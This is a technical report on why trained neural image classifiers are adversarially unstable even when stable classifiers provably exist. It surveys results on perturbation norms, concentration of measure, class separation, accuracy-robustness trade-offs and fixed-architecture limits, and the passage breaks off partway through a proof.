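# Why deep networks are adversarially unstable even when stable networks exist

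## Adversarial perturbations and what it means for a stable network to exist

Adversarial instability is the tendency of a trained neural network to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when someone changes its input by an amount that a person would hardly notice. The usual example is an image classifier, a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "panda". Adding a faint, carefully chosen pattern to the photograph changes the label, even though a person still sees a panda. Random noise of the same strength rarely changes the label.

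For many of the same tasks, mathematicians can prove that there is a network that answers correctly and continues to do so when the input changes slightly, but training produces a different, unstable network. This report examines the proposed explanations, which involve the data, the network's size and starting weights, the training method and the limits of computation.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported this effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and used an optimiser to find the smallest change that would produce that label. This worked on every image they tried, both with small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST, 28 × 28 pixels) and with AlexNet, a photograph classifier. For 64 photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, less than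 two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. One digit network had a test error of 1.54%, yet designed changes averaging 0.065 per pixel made it misclassify every training digit. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger disturbance, gave an error rate of 0%.

The perturbations also carried over between networks, so one unlucky training run could not explain their effect. Perturbations designed against a network trained on one half of the digits, scaled up to 0.1 per pixel, caused a network trained on the other half to misclassify 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

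### Classifiers, ReLU networks and training

Write an input as a vector x of d numbers. For an MNIST digit d is 784, one brightness value per pixel. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a network computes a single number, the score N(x), and the sign of the score is its answer. A two-layer ReLU network has the form

N(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₖ max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ).

Each of the k terms is a unit. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by the weight v. The function max(0, t), which replaces negative values with zero, is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer of units into the next. Because max(0, t) is linear on either side of zero, the input space divides into regions, and the score is a linear function inside each region. The architecture is the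 number of layers and the number of units in each layer. Training adjusts the weights while the architecture stays fixed.

Training starts with random weights, a set of labelled examples, and a loss function that measures the error in each answer. A common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yN(x))), which is 0.13 when the score N(x) has size 2 and the correct sign, and 2.13 when it has size 2 and the wrong sign. Gradient descent then repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest. This total includes only the losses on the examples themselves, not on inputs close to them.

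### Perturbations, radii and errors

An adversarial perturbation of x is a vector δ, no larger than a stated size ε, such that the classifier gets x right and x + δ wrong. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) also requires that a ground-truth classifier, which stands for the label a human would give, assign x and x + δ to the same class. This excludes changes that really turn a 3 into a 7, since the network should then change its label. Definitions that simply use x's label for x + δ work as long as ε is too small to change an input's true class.

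The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. If every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.1 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A claim of stability is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the norm and ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that neither norm perfectly models human perception, but both are explicit enough to prove theorems about.

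The robust radius of a classifier at x is the size of the smallest perturbation of x that changes its output. A stable network must be correct as well as have a large robust radius, because a classifier that returns "+1" for every input has an infinite radius.

A classifier can be accurate without being stable, as this example adapted from Petersen and Zech shows. Let u and v be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Every input that occurs is a multiple λu, with λ between −1 and 1, and its true label is the sign of λ. The classifier sign(u·x) is always right, and its robust radius at x = u is 1 in the ℓ2 norm. A second classifier, sign(w·x) with w = 0.1u + 0.995v, is also always right, because its score on the data is 0.1λ, which has the same sign as λ. But its robust radius at u is only 0.1, because subtracting slightly more than 0.1w from u flips the sign. The two classifiers give the same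 label to every natural input, so testing them on such inputs cannot reveal the difference in stability. The data never vary along v, so no example penalises the weight that the second classifier puts on that direction.

Two averages over the data record this difference. Clean error is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input as it stands. Robust error is the probability that some perturbation of size at most ε leads to a wrong label:

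clean error = P[f(x) ≠ y],  robust error = P[f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε].

Robust error is always at least as large as clean error, because δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation. In the tilted example with ε = 0.1, the clean error is zero and the robust error is nearly 100%. The untilted classifier has a robust error of about 10%, which comes entirely from inputs within 0.1 of the true boundary, where no classifier could do better on both sides of the boundary.

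Robust error is hard to measure on a real network. An attack that finds a harmful δ proves the network is unstable at that input, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Exact computation is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, so no known efficient method works for every network. The Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of change in the score to change in the input, sometimes provides a guarantee. If that constant is L and the score at x is on the correct side of the threshold by s, no perturbation smaller than s/L can flip the answer. With s = 2 and L = 4, the robust radius is at least 0.5.

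For deep networks, this guarantee is usually far too weak to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of each weight layer of AlexNet. The eight bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. If the top class leads by 1 in score, the guarantee then covers only input changes of size about a millionth. They noted that a large bound does not prove that adversarial perturbations exist.

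The standard remedy, adversarial training, puts the worst perturbation into the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers, where θ stands for all the weights and L(θ, x, y) now stands for the loss on an example:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

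The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. In practice the attack starts from a random point within ε of x, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its value in x, and repeats. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, the network would be stable on the data by definition. But the search can miss a worse perturbation, and the loss stays well above zero. The best network of Mądry and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, was 46% accurate under their strongest attack (the section on trained networks has current figures).

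### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier has the score s(x) = w·x + b, and for it the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Suppose each coordinate may change by at most ε. Changing coordinate i by δᵢ shifts the score by wᵢδᵢ, which is at most ε|wᵢ|, and an attacker attains that in every coordinate at once by matching the sign of δᵢ to the sign of wᵢ. The largest possible shift is therefore

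ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The robust radius in the ℓ∞ norm is the absolute value of the score divided by this sum of absolute weights. In the ℓ2 norm, the same reasoning gives the absolute value of the score divided by the Euclidean length of w.

Suppose a linear classifier for MNIST-sized images has 784 weights, each 0.05 or −0.05, and gives an image a score of 2. The absolute weights add up to 39.2, so changing each pixel by 2/39.2 = 0.051, or 13 of the 255 brightness steps, can bring the score to zero. With the same score and weight size, an image of only 16 pixels would have a sum of 0.8 and need a change of 2.5 per pixel, which is more than the whole range from black to white. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and each would need to change by only 0.00027, about a fifteenth of a brightness step.

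Random changes of the same size have a much smaller effect. If each of the 784 pixels independently moves up or down by 0.051 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.051 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.07. The designed change moves the score by 2, which is 28 times as much. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so the advantage of designed changes over random ones grows with the dimension. This fits the 2013 results comparing designed distortions with noise.

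High dimension alone does not make a linear classifier fragile. In the photograph calculation, the score stayed at 2 while the number of weights grew. Suppose instead that a linear classifier separates uniformly dark images, with every pixel at 0.25, from uniformly light ones, with every pixel at 0.75. It uses a weight of 0.05 on each pixel and a threshold halfway between the two kinds of image. With 784 pixels, the score is 9.8 in size and the robust radius is 9.8/39.2 = 0.25. Doubling the number of pixels doubles both the score and the sum of the absolute weights, so the radius stays at 0.25. A linear classifier is fragile in high dimension when its score is small compared with the sum of its absolute weights, which depends on the data and the learned weights.

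This does happen on real digits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after a worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel. The change is visible, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people still read them easily. Adversarial training also has an explicit form for a linear classifier, because the inner maximum just lowers the correct-side score by ε‖w‖₁. In the 784-weight example, ε = 0.02 cuts a score of 2 to about 1.22 and roughly doubles the logistic loss, from 0.13 to 0.26.

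Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same mechanism explains deep networks, which engineers build to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Their fast gradient sign method replaces w with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, in a single step. With ε = 0.25, it raised one deep digit classifier's error rate to 89.4%. The attack works, but the explanation is weaker because it assumes that the original and altered images lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions, with more bends in the score along the attack direction than along a random one. The formula that is exact for linear classifiers therefore describes deep networks only roughly.

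Another reason linearity cannot fully explain adversarial instability is that a deep network, unlike a linear score, can be flat around every training point and still take different values at different points, as Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out. We therefore still need to explain why training does not produce such a network.

### What "a stable network exists" can mean

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives four mutually exclusive reasons why every known method might fail to produce a stable classifier: no stable classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data suffice but the computation is intractable, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. For networks, "exists" can mean several things. One can ask for a network that is stable on a finite training set, on the whole data distribution, or within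 a given architecture. One can also ask whether a learner can identify such a network from samples, whether any algorithm can compute it, and whether gradient descent finds it. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

For a finite training set, a stable network nearly always exists. Petersen and Zech prove that if no two points with different labels coincide, some ReLU network labels every point correctly and is stable around each one up to half the smallest distance between opposite labels. If the closest such pair is 6 apart, the network is stable up to 3, and no classifier could do better for both points of that pair. The theorem does not cover new inputs. A network could return +1 in a small ball around each positive training point and −1 everywhere else. It would have zero robust error on the training set but misclassify almost every new positive example.

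Stability over the whole distribution is a stronger requirement than stability on the training points. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct and stable to perturbations of size up to r across the distribution. The paper measures this separation only on the available images and acknowledges that this does not establish it for the distribution. The theorem also allows the classifier to be any function, so there may be no network of practical size that computes it. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that roughly N × d weights are enough to stably fit N well-separated training points in d dimensions, but low robust error on new data can require a number of weights exponential in d, even when the classes are linearly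 separable.

The number of weights a network needs to fit a training set stably depends on the ratio of the stability radius to the distance between classes. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, find that a small ratio requires no more weights than ordinary fitting, and that the number grows with the ratio. A fixed architecture may therefore be large enough for an accurate network but not for a stable one. For any architecture chosen before the data are known, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, construct problems on which it cannot be both accurate and stable.

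Even if the architecture contains a stable network, a learner still has to find it from examples alone. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough if the learner can search through all the candidates, which can take exponential time. They also construct a task where a flat boundary that classifies inputs accurately is easy to learn, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a stable classifier. However, any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many such averages to find a stable classifier for this task. They include stochastic gradient descent among these algorithms.

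Gradient descent can miss a stable network even when one is easy to construct. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies training sets whose points are nearly perpendicular to one another and have length √d. It gives explicit weights for a two-layer ReLU network that fits such a set and withstands perturbations of a size proportional to √d. Gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, also fits the set, but the network it approaches can be fooled by much smaller perturbations. When the number of points is proportional to d and their inner products stay bounded, a perturbation whose length does not grow with d is enough to change the predicted class of every training example.

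## When the data allow a classifier that is both accurate and stable

The data limit how stable an accurate classifier can be, whatever the architecture or training method. If inputs of different classes lie very close together, no classifier can be both accurate and stable on them, so there is none for training to find. Several papers from 2018 proved that this happens for broad families of high-dimensional data. Later papers argued that photographs do not belong to those families. The two sets of theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how widely the data spread.

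### Small error sets on a high-dimensional sphere

In high dimensions, almost every point of a sphere lies close to any set that covers a non-negligible share of it, a fact called concentration of measure. We can see how this works by picking a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions, the set of all vectors of length 1. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. When n is large, each coordinate is almost exactly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the standard deviation is 0.018.

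Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of this sphere, and all its errors are in a cap, the part of the sphere where the first coordinate exceeds some height. The first coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√3072. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the cap begins at height 2.33/√3072 = 0.042. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is about 0.042 away from an error, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at height 0.98, and its edge is 1.37 from the equator along the surface.

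The cap is also the most favourable arrangement of the errors. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes enclose a given volume most compactly, implies that any other set with 1% of the surface is at least as close to the average point. Lowering the error rate doesn't help much either. At one error in a million, the best cap begins 4.75 standard deviations out, at a height of 0.086, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only roughly doubles the distance.

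Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on two artificial classes, points on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran an attack that moves a point only along its own sphere, so that its true label stays the same. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, where the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. For an error rate of one in ten million, the cap formula gives a distance of 0.23, so the network was not much more fragile than that tiny error rate would force it to be. In 60 further networks of three architectures, the distance to the nearest error was close to the formula's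 value whenever the error rate was high enough to measure.

Yet these data allow a stable classifier. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 is always right, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer. The cap argument does not apply to this rule because the rule makes no errors. The puzzle on the spheres is therefore why a trained network still makes a few.

Gilmer and colleagues could see the reason in a simpler network, whose units square their inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

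α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. But at a random point of the inner sphere each squared coordinate is around 1/500, so the sum comes out close to the average of the coefficients. Random examples therefore test little more than that average. After training on a million examples, the network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, although 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range. An attacker only has to move the input towards an axis with a bad coefficient. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the same network did reach a perfect solution. In another run they started from perfect weights, and after 1,000 training steps adversarial perturbations had appeared: the average loss had gone down while the worst-case loss had gone up.

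*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, a 2018 paper, reports that another learning method, given a modest amount of data from the spheres, produces a classifier that is near-perfect even under attack. Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training example, fails on the spheres. Two points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, while an outer and an inner point are only 1.64 apart, so the closest training example to an outer point is usually on the inner sphere and has the wrong label.

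### Limits that hold even without errors

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to classifiers that may make no errors. Instead of the set of errors, they looked at the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives some answer other than c. If answer c covers at most half the sphere, this other set covers at least half, and almost every point of the sphere lies close to it. Their theorem states that the share of class c that is misclassified, or that a perturbation of size ε can move to another answer, is at least

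1 − 0.63 V e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

Here V is the highest density of class c relative to a uniform distribution over the sphere. It is the only property of the data in the formula.

Suppose two classes each fill one half of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions. A classifier that checks the sign of the first coordinate is always right, and V is 2. With ε = 0.1, fewer than three points in ten million are safe from a perturbation of that size, and these data rule out such stability for every classifier. But moving a point across the equator changes its true class, so the perturbation is not adversarial under Petersen and Zech's definition, which requires the true label to stay the same. This is a weakness in the theorem as an account of adversarial perturbations, because it does not distinguish perturbations that make a classifier err from those that change the true class.

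Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere, and for these Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound. In the ℓ2 norm, the vulnerable share is at least

1 − U e^(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class and equals 1 for a uniform spread over the cube. Everything now depends on U, which can be astronomically large. Suppose the images of a class use only half the range of each of 784 pixels and spread evenly within it. Then U is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, and the bound is negative, hence empty, until ε reaches 9.3. That is a third of the cube's diagonal, hardly a small perturbation. Real digits use far less of the cube than this.

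The formula is the same for the ℓ∞ norm, which makes it nearly useless there. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or 0.031, which gives a bound of 1 − 5.1U. This is negative even for perfectly uniform images. The paper acknowledges this weakness and notes that some sets come close to attaining the bound, so a better proof could not improve it much in general.

Shafahi and colleagues also argue that high dimension alone does not explain the instability. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, which raises the number of values per image from 784 to 3,136 without changing the classification problem. They proved that the best achievable ℓ2 stability exactly doubles, as does the ℓ2 length of each image. Ordinary training nevertheless produced more fragile networks on the enlarged digits. The training must be at fault,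 because the data still allowed the same relative stability. CIFAR-10 images have almost the same dimension as the enlarged digits, yet networks for them were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute at least part of this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class more thinly and lowers U. Nobody can measure U for photographs, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

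Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption about how images arise instead of one about their density. A generative model is a function that turns a list z of d random normal numbers into an image. They assume that the data come from such a function and that it is smooth: changing z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. Any classifier of the images then also divides up the space of z. If no answer takes up more than half of the probability, the version of the cap argument for normal distributions gives

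share of images whose label changes within a distance η ≥ 1 − 1.25 e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. Suppose we scale the images so that their average length matches that of z, about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of length 2L is then 20% of the average image length when d = 100, but only 2% when d = 10,000.

The proof doesn't depend on the classifier being a network, so it also applies to people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth function of very many independent, normally distributed numbers. A simpler reason to doubt the assumption in this form is that a smooth function turns a continuous path in z into a continuous path of images. Any cat image could then be morphed into a dog image through images that also belong to the data, with no gap between the classes. The paper also considers a looser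 version of the assumption that allows jumps, for which the bound is weaker.

Fawzi and colleagues also compared their limit with real classifiers. They fitted a generative model with d = 100 to CIFAR-10 and calculated that any classifier must change its label on a quarter of the images under perturbations no more than 10% as long as the image. An attack did this with perturbations of about 0.02% of the image's length for two ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. These networks were 50 to 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires, so if the model of the data is right, the limit set by the data accounts for little of their fragility.

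Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. Unlike points on a sphere, the digits vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. A region at one end of the direction of greatest variation can contain 1% of the digits and be at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. A classifier with a 1% error rate could in principle keep its errors that far away. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had its errors at an average distance of 1.3, while the estimated distance for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had a 1.4% error rate, was 5.0.

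### How far apart real images lie

If the classes have a clear gap between them, a stable classifier exists, as the theorem of Yang and colleagues in the previous section states. With two classes, their construction is short enough to give in full. Let D₊(x) and D₋(x) be the distances from x to the nearest possible input of each class, and suppose the classes lie at least 2r apart. The score is

f(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x)) / 2r.

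At an input of the positive class, D₊ is zero and D₋ is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. A perturbation of size t changes each distance by at most t, and the score by at most t/r. The sign therefore stays correct as long as t is smaller than r.

Yang and colleagues measured the gap in the ℓ∞ norm for four image datasets. Two of these are SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in a few broad classes.

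| Collection | Smallest distance between differently labelled training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image | Usual budget ε | Half the training distance, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 18 |

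They first removed a few duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance is 0.106, more than three times the budget, so a classifier of the kind above would withstand every permitted perturbation of these training images. An ordinary network they trained on CIFAR-10 was 93.8% accurate on clean test images and 0% under attack with that budget. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and stability comes from current training methods, not from the task itself.

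The measurements are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because samples in high dimensions lie far apart even when the classes touch. Among 10,000 points drawn from the sphere whose two halves are the two classes, the closest pair with different labels will still be more than 1.2 apart, although no classifier for those data is stable to perturbations of 0.1. We would therefore expect a large gap between samples whether or not the classes touch. People provide better evidence. They still name photographs correctly after any change of 8 brightness steps per pixel, so whatever rule they follow is fairly accurate and stable to changes of that size.

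Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what this observation about people implies about the data. Suppose the data lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and some classifier has a robust error of at most β against ℓ2 perturbations of size ε. They prove that at least one class must then have at least a fraction 1 − β of its inputs in a region of volume at most Ce^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

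This is because an input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region with its label. Trimming a layer of thickness ε off a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume, and the safe inputs have to fit into what remains. For example, when a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions shrinks to radius 0.9, it keeps 0.9³⁰⁷² of its volume, or about one part in 10¹⁴¹. So if people are stable on photographs, most photographs of at least one class occupy a tiny part of the space of pixel values. That seems right, because a random setting of the pixels looks like static.

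Pal and colleagues also require that each class rarely falls within 2ε of the regions where the others concentrate, since two classes could concentrate in the same small region. With this added condition, they prove that a stable classifier exists. They also construct an example on the sphere where the bound of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't rule out a stable classifier. One class lies in a cap of radius 0.1 around a fixed point, with its distance from that point uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density has no upper limit, which makes V infinite and the bound vacuous. A flat boundary at the edge of the cap separates the classes. With ε = 0.01, only the tenth of the first class nearest the edge is vulnerable, along with a negligible part of the second, which lies almost entirely near the equator. If the classes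 are equally common, robust error is about 5%.

Pal and colleagues stress that their theorem proves existence and gives no general way of finding the classifier.

### One reliable feature against many weak ones

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured a fall from 92.2% to 79.6% on CIFAR-10 when they trained against perturbations of 8 brightness steps. They devised a small artificial problem to show how such a loss could be unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input coordinate equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d further coordinates is a normal random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

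With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of these weak coordinates is almost useless for predicting y. But their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10000 = 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time, more often than the reliable first coordinate. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak coordinate. This moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the weak coordinates now have exactly the same distribution as those of the opposite class. The attacker can also change the first coordinate by at most 0.06, but flipping its sign would take a change of more than 1.

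Every classifier for this problem, linear or not, faces the same trade-off, and the proof takes only a few lines. Say that the weak coordinates "point to" the class whose distribution they follow. Let A be the probability that the classifier answers against them when the first coordinate agrees with them, and B the probability that it answers against them when the first coordinate disagrees. Without an attack, the weak coordinates point to the true label, so answering against them is an error. The first coordinate agrees with them with probability p, which gives

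clean error = pA + (1 − p)B.

Under the attack, the weak coordinates point to the wrong label, so answering against them is correct. The first coordinate now disagrees with them with probability p:

accuracy under attack = pB + (1 − p)A.

Multiply the clean error by p/(1 − p). The term in B becomes exactly pB. The term in A becomes p²A/(1 − p), which is at least (1 − p)A because p is at least one half. Therefore

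robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error.

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with a clean error of 1% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with a clean error of 4% at most 76%. The best compromise is to ignore the weak coordinates and predict the sign of the first coordinate, which is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for slightly larger η, a linear support vector machine trained on the ordinary loss is more than 99% accurate on clean inputs but less than 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p in both cases.

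In this problem no classifier has a robust accuracy above 95%, so more data, a larger network or a better algorithm would not help. This report is mainly about a different situation, in which a stable and accurate network exists but training fails to produce it. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to two features of the construction. Normal distributions have no outer edge, so the two classes overlap. The attacker's budget of 2η is also as large as the distance between the class means in each weak coordinate, whereas the usual budgets for images are several times smaller than the measured distances between classes.

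Even when a stable classifier exists, a network may come to rely on fragile features, meaning coordinates that an attacker can easily reverse, as in the model. This can happen because training on the ordinary loss rewards any coordinate that helps to predict the label, however fragile it is (a later section describes experiments on predictive but fragile features in real images). *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, a 2026 paper, reaches a general form of this conclusion for losses that are linear in the features. For these losses, the gap between clean and robust accuracy comes entirely from the fragile features and is at most their contribution to clean accuracy.

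Even when a stable classifier exists, a learner may be unable to find it. For any size of training set, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* constructs a family of distributions in which one coordinate gives the label exactly. A learner easily finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy, and a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists. But every learning algorithm's robust accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%, because the training examples do not contain enough information to identify the stable classifier.

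### Why random noise does not find the perturbations

In high dimensions, testing a classifier's stability by adding random noise to its inputs can miss almost all of its instability. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, a 2015 paper, had already proved that the ratio between the random noise a linear classifier can withstand and the smallest perturbation that changes its answer is proportional to √d. The digit example in the previous section illustrated this ratio.

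Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, worked out how unlikely a random hit is. Suppose that an input lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and that the tester draws noise uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it. The probability that the noisy input falls on the other side is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

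For a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072 and noise five times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, this is about 3 in 10²⁸. With noise ten times as long, it is still one in ten million. The noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and only its component along one of them counts.

Sutton and colleagues also give a model in which a classifier is accurate and apparently stable, yet easy to attack. Each class is uniform over a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are only 0.1 apart, so the balls overlap almost completely. In 10,000 dimensions, the plane halfway between the centres still classifies all but about two points in a million correctly, because nearly all the volume of each ball lies close to the plane through its own centre. Most points therefore lie about 0.05 from the boundary, and a perturbation of length 0.1 towards it changes the classification of all but about two in a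 million. A random perturbation of length up to 0.1 has at most a 0.003% chance of causing an error, and one of length up to 1 has at most a 4.4% chance. The gradient of the loss points straight at the boundary, so an attacker can find the harmful direction immediately. They extend these results to other distributions and to moderately curved boundaries.

Their experiments on trained networks show the effect the theory predicts, but its size matches less well. For CIFAR-10, they trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart, with a median test accuracy of 95.8%. An attack succeeded on 90% of test images, and for each of these vulnerable images they drew 2,000 random perturbations. When these were up to twice as long as the successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 changed the answer for 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. A flat boundary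 would give at most 0.02% even at ten times the length, so either the boundaries of these networks must bend towards the images in more than one direction, or the attacks must have missed shorter perturbations. On much larger ImageNet photographs, random perturbations ten times as long as the attack changed the answer for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images with one standard network and 1.4% with another.

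In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adding even large amounts of noise to the training images left the networks about as easy to attack as before and made them much less accurate.

A classifier that fails a noise test, however, certainly has small adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, a 2019 paper, derives this from the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, in which flat boundaries take the place of caps. If we add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value of a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 of an error in the ℓ2 norm, while the noise itself has a length of about 5.5.

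## Networks whose size is fixed before the data arrive

Bastounis and colleagues prove that for certain classification problems, once there are enough data points, every network of a size chosen in advance is either inaccurate or unstable, while a larger network is both accurate and stable. They posted the theorem in 2021 and published it in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* in 2025. They offer it as a mathematical explanation of why deep learning produces unstable classifiers. The central step of the proof uses only elementary facts about straight lines.

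### What the theorem states

Each input is a list of d ≥ 2 numbers between 0 and 1, and a function f gives its true label, 0 or 1. The ReLU network has hidden layers of N₁, N₂, …, N_{L−1} units and classifies an input as 1 when its score is at least ½. The sample consists of r training points and s test points, all drawn independently from the same distribution.

The order of the choices matters. The labelling f comes first, then a norm and a perturbation size ε, and then the distribution of inputs, which may depend on ε. Only after that does someone choose the architecture, a failure probability p, a number q of points, and the sample sizes. A single distribution therefore defeats every architecture, provided that the sample is large enough:

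r + s ≥ C · max{ p⁻³, [q (N₁+1)(N₂+1)⋯(N_{L−1}+1)]^(3/2) },

where C is a fixed constant. Under this condition, with probability greater than 1 − p, all of the following hold:

- Some network with the chosen architecture labels every training and test point correctly. It minimises the training cost for any cost function that is zero only when all the outputs equal the labels.
- For every network with the chosen architecture, there is one perturbation, smaller than ε and confined to at most two coordinates, that leaves the network wrong on at least q of the points when someone adds it to them.
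- A network with another architecture labels every point correctly and continues to do so when each coordinate changes by up to (Cn)⁻⁴, where n is the larger of r and s, divided by p.

The perturbation is universal, meaning that the same vector works for all q points. The theorem also holds when any increasing or decreasing function is applied to the network's score before the threshold, so choosing a different threshold does not help. Bastounis and colleagues say that similar proofs work for some variants of ReLU, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero.

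### Points whose second coordinate gives away the label

The data in the proof are an infinite sequence of points, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first coordinate of point k is

x₁ = a/(k + 1 − κ),

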